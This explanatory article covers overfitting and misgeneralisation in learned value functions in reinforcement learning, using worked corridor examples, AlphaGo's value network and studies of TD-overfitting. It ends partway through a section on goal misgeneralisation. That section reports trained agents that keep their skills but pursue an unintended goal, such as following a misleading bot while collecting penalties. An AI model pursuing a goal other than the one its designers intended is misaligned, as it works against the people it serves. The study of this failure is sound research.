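# Overfitting and misgeneralisation in learned value functions under distribution shift

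## What a learned value function is and how it is tested

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward. Many of its methods depend on a value function, which gives the expected future reward from a situation, or from taking a particular action in it. Outside very simple problems nobody knows the true value function, so an algorithm fits one to data. The fitted function can overfit, matching accidents of its training sample, or it can misgeneralise, giving accurate values on the kind of data it learned from but wrong values on other kinds. More data of the same kind usually reduces overfitting but may not reduce misgeneralisation, so it matters which one caused a bad estimate.

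### States, rewards and returns

A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board or the position and speed of a robot. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward $r$. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state.

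The agent's aim is reward over the whole run, not just at the next step. The return from time $t$ adds up all the rewards from then on, and multiplies each by one more factor of $\gamma$ than the reward before it. This $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, uses a corridor small enough to work out by hand. It has three squares in a column, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, with an exit at each end, and the agent can move up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit, just below $s_3$, earns a reward of 1. Every other move earns 0. Three moves down from $s_1$ therefore bring rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is

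$$0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81.$$

An agent that turns back once at $s_2$ needs five moves, and its return is $0.9^4$, about 0.66, so discounting favours the shorter route. With $\gamma = 1$, both routes would have a return of 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter one. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward would count. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

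A value function is the expected return. It comes in two forms, one for states and one for actions:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi(G_t \mid s_t = s), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi(G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Both values depend on the policy. For example, $s_1$ is worth 0.81 to an agent that always moves down and 0 to one that always moves up. If the agent follows the best policy afterwards, moving down from $s_2$ is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth about 0.73, because after moving up the agent has to come back.

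The return from now is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big(r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big).$$

For the best policy, the corresponding equation for actions is $Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big)$, where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. In the corridor, the value 0.81 at $s_1$ is the reward of 0 plus the discount factor 0.9 times the value 0.9 at $s_2$.

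### Two ways to learn the values

A computer can solve the Bellman equation directly when there are few states and the environment's behaviour is known exactly, but usually neither condition holds. Backgammon alone has around $10^{20}$ positions, far too many for a table with one entry each. Practitioners instead use a function $V_w(s)$, typically a neural network, with adjustable weights $w$. Learning then becomes a regression problem in which each state in the data has a target number $y$, and the algorithm adjusts $w$ to reduce the squared difference between $V_w(s)$ and $y$. The two main approaches differ in their choice of target.

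One approach takes the observed return as the target, $y = G_t$. This is Monte Carlo estimation. Its targets are correct on average, but each one sums many chance events, so they scatter widely. The other approach looks one step ahead and fills in the rest with the current estimate, $y = r + \gamma V_w(s')$. The gap between this target and the present estimate is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

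$$\delta = r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s).$$

When the values are stored in a table, the update adds a fraction of $\delta$ to the entry for $s$. Learning an estimate from another estimate in this way is called bootstrapping. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that bootstrapping is useful in practice because a TD target is available at every step, whereas a Monte Carlo target requires the whole episode.

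Murphy traces a bootstrapping method, Q-learning, through the corridor. Every entry of the table starts at 0, and each update replaces the old entry with its target. In the first episode the agent wanders and eventually leaves by the bottom exit, which changes only $Q(s_3, \text{down})$, to 1. In the second episode the move from $s_2$ to $s_3$ has the target $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and in the third the move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ has the target 0.81. The effect of the reward spreads back one square per episode, whereas a Monte Carlo method would have updated every square on the route at the end of the first episode. Errors spread back in the same way. If the entry for $s_3$ had been 2 instead of 1, the target for $s_2$ would have been 1.8.

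With a table, TD learning converges to the correct values under suitable conditions, and Q-learning does so if the agent keeps visiting every combination of state and action. With a neural network it can diverge, partly because the target depends on the same weights that the update changes. An update to a table changes only one entry, but because all states share a network's weights, an update to the network changes the estimates for many states at once, including states that never appeared in the data. A learned value function can therefore produce a number for any input, whether or not there was any evidence for it.

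### What the values are for

The most direct use of a value function is choosing actions. Given $Q(s,a)$, the agent takes the available action with the highest value. Only the ranking of the actions affects this choice, so adding 5 to every estimate in the corridor would change no decision. But overrating just the move up from $s_2$ by 0.2 would raise its estimate from about 0.73 to 0.93, above the 0.9 for moving down, and the agent would go the wrong way.

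Value functions also supply training targets. In bootstrapping, a value function's own estimates help to train it. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic), and use the critic's estimates to update the actor. If an action leads to a positive TD error, the result was better than the critic estimated, and the update makes that action more likely.

The remaining use is in search. A program with a model of its environment can try out sequences of moves before making one, but it has to stop somewhere. It looks $d$ steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards, and lets a value estimate stand in for everything beyond:

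$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_{t+d-1} + \gamma^d V_w(s_{t+d}).$$

Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero judge positions with a learned value function. Accurate estimates save much of the searching, but if the function overrates the position at the end of a line of moves, the whole line can look better than it is.

### Training, validation and test data

To test a fitted function, practitioners usually divide data from the same source into three sets. They use the training data to fit the weights and the validation data to choose between versions of the function, such as a large or a small network, or one trained for a shorter or longer time. Once all the choices are made, they use the test data for a final measurement. They need a separate test set because the version that scores best out of many on the validation data has probably had some luck on those particular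 examples, so its validation score overstates how good it is.

Each example for a value function pairs a state, or a state and an action, with a return observed from it. Whether an example counts as new depends on what the designers sampled. Murphy distinguishes generalising across states within one environment from generalising across environments. In a video game that generates a new level for every episode, holding back some states from a level used in training is a much weaker test than holding back whole levels.

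### Error in the sample, on P and in use

$P$ is the distribution that the training data come from, and $Q$ is the distribution of inputs and returns when the function is in use. Distribution shift means that $P$ and $Q$ differ. The notation $Q(s,a)$ is also standard in this field, but it denotes the value of an action, not a distribution.

For a fitted value function $f$, take the squared difference between its estimate and the return as the error on one example. Three averages of that error are of interest:

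- $L_S(f)$, the sample error: the average over the training sample $S$.
- $L_P(f)$: the expected error on a fresh example from $P$.
- $L_Q(f)$: the expected error on an example from $Q$, which is what anyone using the function cares about.

Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

$$L_Q(f) = L_S(f) + \big(L_P(f) - L_S(f)\big) + \big(L_Q(f) - L_P(f)\big).$$

Error in use is thus the sample error, plus the gap in error from the sample to $P$, plus the gap from $P$ to $Q$. Overfitting concerns the first gap and misgeneralisation the second.

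The corridor can illustrate all three. Suppose the agent always moves down, and a fitted function has squared errors of 0.10 at $s_1$, 0.02 at $s_2$ and 0.01 at $s_3$. In training, examples come from the three squares with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. A sample of ten contains none from $s_1$, two from $s_2$ and eight from $s_3$, which is not an unusual draw. In use, the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%.

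| Quantity | Weights on $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sample error, $L_S$ | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.012 |
| Expected error on $P$, $L_P$ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.021 |
| Expected error on $Q$, $L_Q$ | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.075 |

The error in use, 0.075, is the sum of 0.012 from the sample, 0.009 from the gap between the sample and $P$, and 0.054 from the gap between $P$ and $Q$. The rows all use the same function and differ only in how the squares are weighted.

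A larger sample from $P$ would bring the sample error closer to $L_P$, but it would not bring $P$ closer to $Q$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, makes the same distinction: classical theory controls the difference between sample error and expected error under $P$, and a shift adds a further term, which disappears if $Q = P$.

In most tasks, unlike this corridor, returns are partly random. Even the true value function then has a mean squared error against individual returns equal to their variance. If returns are noisier in use than in training, the gap from $P$ to $Q$ grows even if the value estimates are no worse.

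Recht and colleagues (2019) make a similar split for image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected a new test set meant to resemble the old one for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then divided the change in a classifier's score between the two test sets into an adaptivity gap (which arises when people tune models against the old test set), a distribution gap, and a gap due to random sampling of the new images. With 10,000 new images, the 95% confidence interval on accuracy is at most about one percentage point either way, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain a much larger drop. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applies the same division to models that answer questions about a text, using new test sets from several sources. Both papers start from a test score, whereas the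 split above starts from training error, but their distribution gap is the same kind of quantity as the gap from $P$ to $Q$.

Theorists prove bounds on the gap from $P$ to $Q$, because this algebra does not predict its size. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) restates a classical bound for classifiers, which also has three terms. The first is training error, the second depends on how far apart the two input distributions are, and the third depends on how well any single function of the permitted kind could do on both distributions at once. If no such function does well on both, low training error gives little assurance of low error in use.

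### Kinds of shift, and coverage

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several kinds of shift: changes in the starting states, in what the agent observes, in how the environment responds to actions, and in the rewards, alone or in combination. The reversed probabilities in the corridor are a change of starting states, which leaves the true value of every square unchanged. If the reward instead moves from the bottom exit to the top one, the true value of $s_1$ for an agent that always moves down drops from 0.81 to 0, so the old data give the wrong value for $s_1$.

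Even when the true values stay the same, a learned value function's accuracy in use depends heavily on coverage, the extent to which $P$ gives non-negligible probability to the inputs met in use. Coverage was adequate in the example above. The sample of ten missed $s_1$, but $P$ gave it a probability of 10%, so a sample of a hundred would almost certainly have included it. Suppose instead that every training episode starts in $s_3$ and moves straight down to the exit. $P$ then gives $s_1$ no probability, and no amount of data from $P$ will contain it, in the training set or the test set. A table would keep its initial entry for $s_1$, while a neural network would compute a value from weights fitted only to $s_3$.

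For action values, the data must cover actions as well as states. An agent that starts in $s_1$ and always moves down visits all three squares in every episode but never moves up. Even after a thousand episodes, its data contain no information about $Q(s_2, \text{up})$.

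## Overfitting: learning the sample instead of the distribution

Overfitting can happen even when coverage is complete and the distribution stays the same between training and use. Any finite sample contains accidents, such as a lucky win from a bad position, and a flexible function can fit these along with the real pattern.

### What counts as overfitting

A fitted function overfits if it matches its training sample so closely that its error on fresh data from the same distribution is higher than it need be. The last few words imply a comparison. A function $f$ overfits the sample $S$ if the designers could have had another function $g$, perhaps by stopping training earlier or choosing a different network, with

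$$L_S(g) > L_S(f) \quad \text{and} \quad L_P(g) < L_P(f).$$

This means $g$ fits the sample worse than $f$ but predicts fresh data better. If some available function does better than $f$ on both, $f$ has a different problem, such as underfitting, where it has too few weights to represent the pattern.

People often treat zero training error, or a large gap between $L_S$ and $L_P$, as proof of overfitting. Neither is proof. Suppose the bottom exit of the corridor now pays 0 or 2 with equal chance, so that it still pays 1 on average. Suppose also that each episode displays a long random serial number, which has no bearing on the payoff and never comes up twice. Three functions estimate the value of leaving by that exit:

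| Function | Sample error, $L_S$ | Expected error on $P$, $L_P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers with the payoff of the training episode whose serial number is closest | 0 | 2 |
| Answers with the stored payoff for serial numbers from training, and 1 for all others | 0 | 1 |

The closest-number function overfits, because always answering 1 would do better on fresh episodes. The function that falls back on 1 also has zero training error, and its error is 1 higher on the distribution than on the sample. But it does not overfit, because no function can predict fresh payoffs any better.

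### Perfect fits that predict well

Large neural networks can behave rather like that last function. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Without any explicit regularisation, it classified every training image correctly and about 86% of the test images. When they trained the same network on random labels, it still fitted every training image but scored 9.8% on the test, about what guessing would give. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted those too, and test accuracy declined gradually as the share of random labels grew.

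So the network had ample capacity to memorise, but it did not simply memorise when the labels were real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle for the classical theory. If the network could represent only simple functions, its training error on random labels should have been high, but it was low.

In the classical account, a model's error on new data falls as it gains weights and captures more of the pattern, then rises as it begins to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) tested larger models by fitting more and more random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error first followed the classical U-shaped curve. It peaked at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the model had just enough freedom to fit the sample exactly and was useless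 as a classifier. With still more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They called this shape double descent.

At the threshold, essentially only one setting of the weights fits the sample, and the function has to bend sharply to pass through every noisy point. Beyond the threshold, many settings fit exactly, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest weights, which tends to give a smoother function. In an example with ten data points, a measure of the size of the weights dropped from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

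Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. He reproduces both effects with simple linear models, and attributes them to a flexible model combined with a preference for simple solutions. An older theorem makes the idea exact. Suppose that errors lie between 0 and 1, that the $n$ training examples are independent draws from $P$, and that someone has fixed in advance a code for describing functions. If describing $f$ in this code takes $k$ bits, then with probability at least 95%

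$$L_P(f) \le L_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}.$$

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. With 10,000 examples, a function that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a gap of at most 0.19. A function that memorises 10,000 random yes-or-no labels needs about 10,000 bits, which gives a bound of 0.59. That bound is uninformative, because tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5. Wilson cites a more refined bound of the same kind that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%.

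Fitting noise exactly can also be nearly harmless, which statisticians call benign overfitting. (By the definition above, a truly harmless fit is not overfitting at all.) Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the smallest-weight exact fit in linear regression. Up to constant factors, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right)$$

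to the error on fresh data. Here $k$ is the number of directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and $R$ is the effective number of remaining directions, in which they vary little. With $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $R = 100{,}000$, the bracket comes to 0.02. With $R = 2{,}000$ it comes to 0.51. The fit stores the noise in directions that hardly affect predictions, and this works only if there are far more such directions than examples. It also works only under $P$. If the inputs met in use vary strongly in those directions, the stored noise will affect the predictions.

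Some problems even require a near-exact fit. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) studied linear regression with more weights than examples. They proved that when the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is small, any method whose training error stays above a constant times $\sigma^4$ predicts worse than the best one. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, $\sigma^4$ is 0.0001, so the best predictor's training error is far below the noise variance.

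None of this makes larger models safe from overfitting in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes double descent as mainly an effect on variance (how much the fitted function would change with a different sample) and warns against concluding that larger models always generalise better. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent tends to disappear under common practices such as early stopping and generally does not appear in studies of how language models scale. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) gives rigorous accounts for simple models but says a complete theory is still missing.

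Double descent appears in value learning. *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (2023) analyses a least-squares version of TD learning and finds that performance drops suddenly when the number of weights roughly equals the number of distinct states visited. The terms responsible for this drop vanish with stronger regularisation, or as the number of unvisited states goes to zero.

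### AlphaGo's value network

The value function first trained for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a clear example of overfitting. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a value network to predict the result of a game from a board position, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They first used complete games from KGS, an online Go server. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set but never fell below 0.37 on the test set. Predicting 0 for every position would give an error of 1.

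Silver and colleagues traced the problem to the way they had sampled positions. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same target, the final result. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, so 30 million positions from complete games would contain only around 200,000 results. If a network learns to link some distinctive arrangement of stones to one game's result, it reduces its error on about 150 examples at once. Memorising individual games is therefore an efficient way to lower the training error, but it doesn't help with new games.

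Shared targets also stop luck from averaging out. If a player wins from a losing position because the opponent blunders, every earlier position in that game is labelled with the misleading result. In 150 positions from 150 separate games, lucky wins and unlucky losses would largely cancel out.

For the second attempt, Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo's policy network play against itself and collected 30 million positions, each from a different game, so memorising a game's result helped with only one example. The value network's error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, which reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.008. The value network fitted its sample less closely than before but predicted new positions better.

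The two data sets differed in other respects too. One came from human players and the other from self-play, and results in one kind of game may simply be easier to predict. That weakens the comparison between the test errors of 0.37 and 0.234. The gap between training and test error is better evidence, since it compares games of the same kind. (It would have been misleading had the test positions come from the same games as the training positions, because memorised results would then have scored well.)

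Most data in reinforcement learning has this structure because it arrives as trajectories. Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, point out that successive samples are highly correlated, so one more from the same trajectory adds little. They found that withholding some of an agent's experience from training reduces performance less and less as training goes on, which makes it practical to keep a validation set.

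### Overfitting when the targets move

AlphaGo's targets were final game results, which did not change as the network trained. Bootstrapped targets depend on the network's current weights, so training resembles a series of regressions. In each round, the algorithm computes targets from its current value function and fits a new function to them on a finite sample. It can overfit in any round, and any chance patterns it fits carry over into the next round's targets.

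*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) bounds the critic's squared error in one such round by a constant times the sum of three terms:

$$R_{\text{fit}} + R_{\text{app}} + R_{\text{est}}.$$

$R_{\text{fit}}$ measures how far training fell short of the best available fit to the stored data. $R_{\text{app}}$ is the smallest error that any function built on the network's learned features could achieve. $R_{\text{est}}$ accounts for the error from training on a sample rather than the full distribution. It shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the functions the network can represent. Overfitting falls under $R_{\text{est}}$. The bound measures error against that round's target, so all three terms could be small and the critic could still be far from the true values if the target was wrong.

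Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, measured overfitting in Q-learning directly. They used eight small environments, including grid worlds and a pendulum, in which every expectation can be computed exactly. They recorded the sequence of value functions from a normal run, then refitted each one using different amounts of data, which kept the targets the same across conditions. They also computed the validation error exactly, by averaging over the whole distribution instead of estimating it from held-out samples.

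More samples gave lower validation error and, in separate runs, better policies. The lowest validation error came from sampling a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past transitions (each a state, an action, a reward and the next state). This is a little surprising, because much of a replay buffer comes from older policies, while the test used the current policy's distribution. The larger and more varied sample evidently helped more than the mismatch hurt, at least in these environments.

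Fu, Kumar and colleagues also varied the number of updates per sample. Too few updates made learning slow, while too many sped up early progress but led to worse results later. This trade-off matters a lot in robotics, where data are expensive and engineers want to learn as much as possible from each transition.

### Why extra updates can hurt

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, looked for the reason. They trained soft actor-critic, a widely used actor-critic method, on simulated control tasks with between 1 and 20 updates per new transition. On many tasks more updates made the agent worse, most of all on one in which it controls a swimming fish. They tested several explanations in turn:

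- Poor exploration. Agents with bad policies might collect bad data. Li and colleagues gave every agent the same data, recorded from a successful run, and extra updates still hurt.
- A changing data distribution. They shuffled the recorded data so that its distribution stayed constant during training, and extra updates still hurt.
- Overrated unfamiliar actions. They compared the critic's values for the policy's actions with its values for the actions in the data. On some tasks the difference grew as performance fell, but on the fish task it hardly changed.

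Validation TD error, measured on held-out transitions, tracked failure best. On the fish task, more updates generally lowered the training TD error and raised the validation TD error. Li and colleagues concluded that high validation TD error is the main cause of failure in sample-efficient deep reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues' own figures support the weaker claim that validation TD error was slightly better than the other three measures on average. They used each measure to choose among four update rates, and ranked the choices by the reward the agent earned, from 1 (best) to 4. On the fish task, validation TD error had an average rank of 1.36, against 2.44 for training TD error. Across seven tasks, however, validation TD error averaged 1.61 and the other three measures between 1.70 and 1.82. Li and colleagues also say that validation TD error cannot establish overfitting by itself,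 because the targets move and other causes may contribute.

Validation TD error was useful for choosing between regularisers. In one method, several agents learned from a shared replay buffer, each with a different regulariser, and the agent with the lowest validation TD error usually chose the actions. The agents had to share a buffer because TD errors grow with the size of the rewards, so with separate buffers an agent that had learned nothing and received no reward could have had the lowest error. Over 13 tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best single regulariser. On the fish task, choosing by training TD error instead selected the agent with no regularisation, which did worse. Choosing by validation TD error failed on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, where it settled on a poor regulariser.

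### TD-overfitting

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Preston Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) found that larger critics had lower validation TD error, the opposite of what we would expect if high error came from memorising the sample. They varied the critic's width from 256 to 4,096 units, the number of updates per transition from 1 to 8, and the batch size (the number of transitions averaged in each update) from 4 to 4,096. Larger batches make updates less noisy. They collected validation data by running the current policy in a second copy of the environment with a different random seed, and never trained the critic on that data.

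On a simulated humanoid crawling task, wider critics had lower TD error on both training and validation data. Larger batches also lowered training error, but for critics of width 256 and 512 they left validation error flat or raised it. Preston Fu and colleagues named this effect TD-overfitting. In wider critics, it appeared only at much larger batch sizes.

They attribute this to interference between states, which share the network's weights. The interference is strong in a small critic, so an update that fits the targets in one batch also shifts values that will serve as targets later. A larger batch makes each update more precise, so the critic moves more directly towards poor targets. A wide critic can adjust some values with less effect on others.

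To test this, they trained a second, passive critic alongside the main one. It learned by ordinary regression to match the main critic's targets, but did not influence those targets or the agent's behaviour. The size of the main critic mattered far more than the size of the passive critic, the opposite of what we would expect if the problem were a network's ability to fit its sample. When a main critic of width 512 supplied the targets, even a passive critic of width 2,048 had high validation error, which on the crawling task fell slowly or rose during training. When the main critic had width 2,048, passive critics of width 512 or 1,024 matched its targets well and their validation error fell.

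This is why Preston Fu and colleagues say that TD-overfitting is not memorisation. The wider networks had more capacity to memorise and did better on both kinds of data. Critics in TD learning also rarely fit their training targets fully, because the targets keep changing. The effect still resembles overfitting as defined above, since a small critic trained with smaller batches fits its sample worse and does better on fresh data, but the resemblance is imperfect because each run's error is measured against its own targets. The single-round bound described earlier would not reveal the effect. Its $R_{\text{app}}$ term gets smaller with larger batches as well as wider networks, whereas TD-overfitting comes from how one round changes the targets of the next.

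Straying far from the recommended batch size moderately increases the data needed. Runs with batches 8 to 16 times too large needed about 1.3 times as much data to reach the same performance, and runs with batches 8 to 16 times too small needed about 1.5 times as much. All the experiments used simulated robots, so the results may not carry over to critics that work with images or language.

Some reports of critic overfitting may describe misgeneralisation instead. *WCM* (2026) studies robot controllers that take images and instructions as input, and tests them on tasks outside the training distribution. With one training method, performance on those tasks rose and then fell. Replacing the critic's estimates with zero improved performance on those tasks and left it similar on familiar ones. *WCM* treats this as a sign of critic overfitting, but a drop on unfamiliar tasks could equally be misgeneralisation.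 Only a test on fresh data from the training distribution could tell the two apart.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is more data from the same distribution. In the bound above, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many examples cut it to a tenth. The benefit depends on the number of independent examples, as AlphaGo's second data set showed. Near the interpolation threshold, however, more data can increase the error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) considers a model of fixed size with more weights than examples. In double descent, test error peaks when the number of examples reaches the number of weights, so adding examples to such a model can raise its error before lowering it.

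Regularisation makes it harder for a network to fit accidental patterns in its training data. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. Fitting a real pattern outweighs this penalty because it lowers the error on many examples, while fitting an accident in one example usually doesn't lower the error enough. Zhang and colleagues raised test accuracy from about 86% to 89% by adding randomly cropped copies of the images. But their unregularised network already did well, and regularised networks could still fit random labels, so they concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. When training critics, Li and colleagues found that no single regulariser worked well on every task, so they used held-out data to choose one.

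Early stopping limits how closely training fits the details of one sample. The first updates mostly capture what many examples have in common, and later ones increasingly fit the rest, including noise. Justin Fu and colleagues tested the best case for early stopping in Q-learning by running each round of fitting to completion and then picking the intermediate value function with the lowest exact error. This improved performance modestly, but a practitioner does not have the exact error and would have to estimate it from held-out data. Stopping early can also do harm in problems like those of Cheng and colleagues, where good prediction requires a very close fit.

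Enlarging the critic is the least intuitive remedy, because the classical advice for overfitting is to use a smaller model. Justin Fu and colleagues found that large networks did better despite overfitting, because too little capacity caused worse errors. Larger critics also produce better targets, which addresses the cause of TD-overfitting. A slightly larger critic may not help, though, if it brings the number of weights close to the number of states visited. Preston Fu and colleagues recommend enlarging the critic and only mildly increasing the number of updates per transition. Compared with their recommended balance, using extra computation only for updates required about 26% more data on average, and using it only for a larger critic required 11% more.

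## Misgeneralisation: right on the training distribution, wrong outside it

Remedies for overfitting improve a function's predictions on fresh data from the training distribution. A value function can do as well as possible on such data and still be badly wrong when deployed, because the data contained no evidence about some of the inputs it then receives.

### Misgeneralisation and underspecification

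A learned value function $f$ misgeneralises when it has low error on fresh data from the training distribution $P$ but systematic error on inputs that $P$ does not cover. The error is systematic in that more data from $P$ would not average it away. The average error $L_P(f)$ is then close to the lowest any function could achieve on $P$, while $L_Q(f)$ is well above the lowest achievable on $Q$. The comparison is with the lowest achievable error because noisier returns alone would raise $L_Q$.

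A training problem is underspecified when several functions fit the training distribution equally well but differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues apply the term to any training procedure that could return many such functions (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Misgeneralisation is a property of one fitted function, so training on an underspecified problem can still avoid it if it happens to pick a function that is also correct outside the training distribution.

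### A corridor with a coin

This example uses a longer corridor than before, with cells 0 to 10 in a row and a coin in one of them. The agent moves one cell left or right per step. Entering the coin's cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. In training, the coin is always in cell 10. For an agent that walks straight to it, cell 9 has value 1, cell 8 has value 0.9, and cell 0 has value $0.9^9$, about 0.39. The training set has one recorded return for each of cells 0 to 9, and each return includes independent noise with a variance of 0.04.

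Let $x$ be the agent's position and $c$ the coin's. Three functions estimate the value:

- A is $0.9^{|c-x|-1}$, which depends on the distance to the coin.
- B is $0.9^{9-x}$, which depends on the distance to the right-hand end and ignores the coin.
- C is a table of the noisy returns, with one entry per cell.

When $c = 10$, the formulas for A and B give the same number in every training cell. Their expected squared errors therefore agree until the coin moves. The last column below puts the coin in cell 2 and starts the agent in any other cell from 0 to 9 with equal probability:

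| Function | Training returns | Fresh returns, coin at 10 | Fresh returns, coin at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| C | 0 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

C overfits: it matches its own sample exactly, but its error on a fresh return is 0.08 because the stored noise adds to the new noise. Averaging $n$ returns per cell lowers this error to $0.04(1 + 1/n)$, or 0.044 with ten returns and 0.0404 with a hundred. The extra data makes C more like B rather than A, because C has no entry for the coin's position. With the coin in cell 2, C's error never falls below B's 0.18. More of this data can't distinguish A from B either, since both have an error of 0.04 on it.

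When the coin is in cell 2 and the agent is in cell 5, the coin is three moves away, so the correct value is 0.81, but B gives 0.66. This error of 0.15 is smaller than the standard deviation of the noise in a single return, which is 0.2, yet an agent that acts greedily on B earns nothing. Neither neighbouring cell contains the coin, so the agent compares B's estimates for them, which are 0.73 on the right and 0.59 on the left. It therefore walks right until it reaches the end.

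B's estimate for cell 6 is exactly right, because that cell is four moves from both the coin and the right-hand end. Checking only that estimate would reveal no error, but an agent in cell 6 would still walk away from the coin because B ranks the wrong neighbour higher. An agent that starts in cell 0 or 1 would collect the coin by accident on its way to the right, so a test that counted collected coins would record these accidents as successes for B.

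The formula $0.9^{c-x-1}$, which is A without the absolute value, also fits the training data. It is correct when the coin is to the agent's right and wrong when the coin is to its left. So whether a function misgeneralises depends on where it is used. If the coin never left cell 10, B would be a good value function.

This can happen even when coverage is slightly above zero. If the coin were in cell 2 in one of every thousand training episodes, B's expected error would rise by only about 0.00014, far less than the noise of 0.04. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows a similar result for policies, where an agent can end up pursuing the wrong goal if training only approximately maximises average reward.

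### Goal and capability misgeneralisation

The agent that follows B is still good at walking down corridors under the shift, but it pursues something other than the intended goal. This is goal misgeneralisation. In capability misgeneralisation, the agent becomes incompetent instead.

The same corridor can produce both. Suppose a function D stores the average return for every pair of agent and coin positions in its data, and gives 0 for every other pair. With enough training data, D is as accurate as A and B. But when the coin moves to cell 2, D gives 0 everywhere, so an agent using it has no basis for choosing a direction. If it moves at random from cell 5, it eventually reaches the coin, and its expected return is about 0.28. The agent that follows B is competent but earns 0 from the same cell, which is worse than the incompetent agent using D.

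In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in one trained agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order that changed each episode, and it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated skilfully around the obstacles and followed the bot, collecting one penalty after another. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem.

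The two papers that established the term define it slightly differently. For Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent's goal misgeneralises if it earns low reward in the new environment while acting in a goal-directed way. To decide what counts as goal-directed, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the path the agent took. Either it came from an agent trying to maximise some reward function $R$, or it came from a "device" $d$, a fixed rule from observations to actions. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over the possibilities, with prior weights $\eta$:

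$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The behaviour is goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

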